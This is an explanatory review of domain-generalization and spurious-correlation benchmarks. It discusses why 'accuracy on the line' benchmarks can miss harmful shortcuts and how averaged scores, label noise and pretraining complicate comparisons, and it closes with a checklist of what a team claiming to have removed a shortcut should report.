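On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks with this pattern are unsuitable for testing shortcuts, though some researchers had taken the pattern to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the pattern.

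Those datasets came from DomainBed and another collection, WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Good results for ERM on them are therefore little evidence of how well it performs when a shortcut is harmful. In the article's example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs relied on the chest tubes doctors insert as treatment, so it can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

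Average accuracy can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for examples where models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy under shift. They found coherent subsets of such examples, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. A search like this is likely to turn up some examples by chance, but subsets this large are harder to dismiss as chance.

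*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that enough wrong labels in the training data made accuracy on familiar and shifted data negatively correlated. On satellite images, the correlation stayed positive if training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

Benchmarks built around a known shortcut avoid some of these problems but have others. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that some vary the strength of the correlation in training but never reverse it in the test. Most also pair one shortcut with one label, whereas real data can link several backgrounds with several classes. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did badly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like the problem being solved.

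Causal methods do not always beat ERM on benchmarks that contain a harmful shift, but the choice of method can matter a great deal. On the reversed data in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, most penalties barely improved on ERM. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) likewise found that some methods did worse than ERM on three shortcut benchmarks. Its own method, which also uses a few unlabelled examples from the new environment, beat ERM by 38.9 points on the waterbird pictures, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on coloured digits.

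Pretraining complicates all these comparisons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that pretrained weights can leak information about the test environment, most clearly when that environment resembles the pretraining images. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether recent gains come from better methods or only from stronger pretrained networks.

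### What to report

A paper or team that says it has removed a shortcut should report:

1. The assumed causal graph, with separate nodes for the true label and the prediction, and the independence it implies.
2. How often each shortcut value occurs with each label in the training and test data, including any combinations that never occur.
3. Accuracy for every combination of label and shortcut value, with the number of test examples in each.
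4. Accuracy with the association intact, removed and reversed.
5. The share of predictions that change when only S changes, and how the team checked that the edit left the correct answer alone.
6. The share of predictions that change correctly when C changes. Some of these edits should closely resemble the ones the model learned to ignore.
7. The result of the independence test that fits the graph. Any probe results belong under a separate heading, as evidence of what the features contain.
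8. How the team chose the settings, and whether that choice used shortcut labels or data from the test environment.
9. Results for ERM with the same pretrained network and the same amount of tuning.
10. Results for each dataset and training run, as well as the average.
11. Which other shortcuts the team looked for, and which it could not test.
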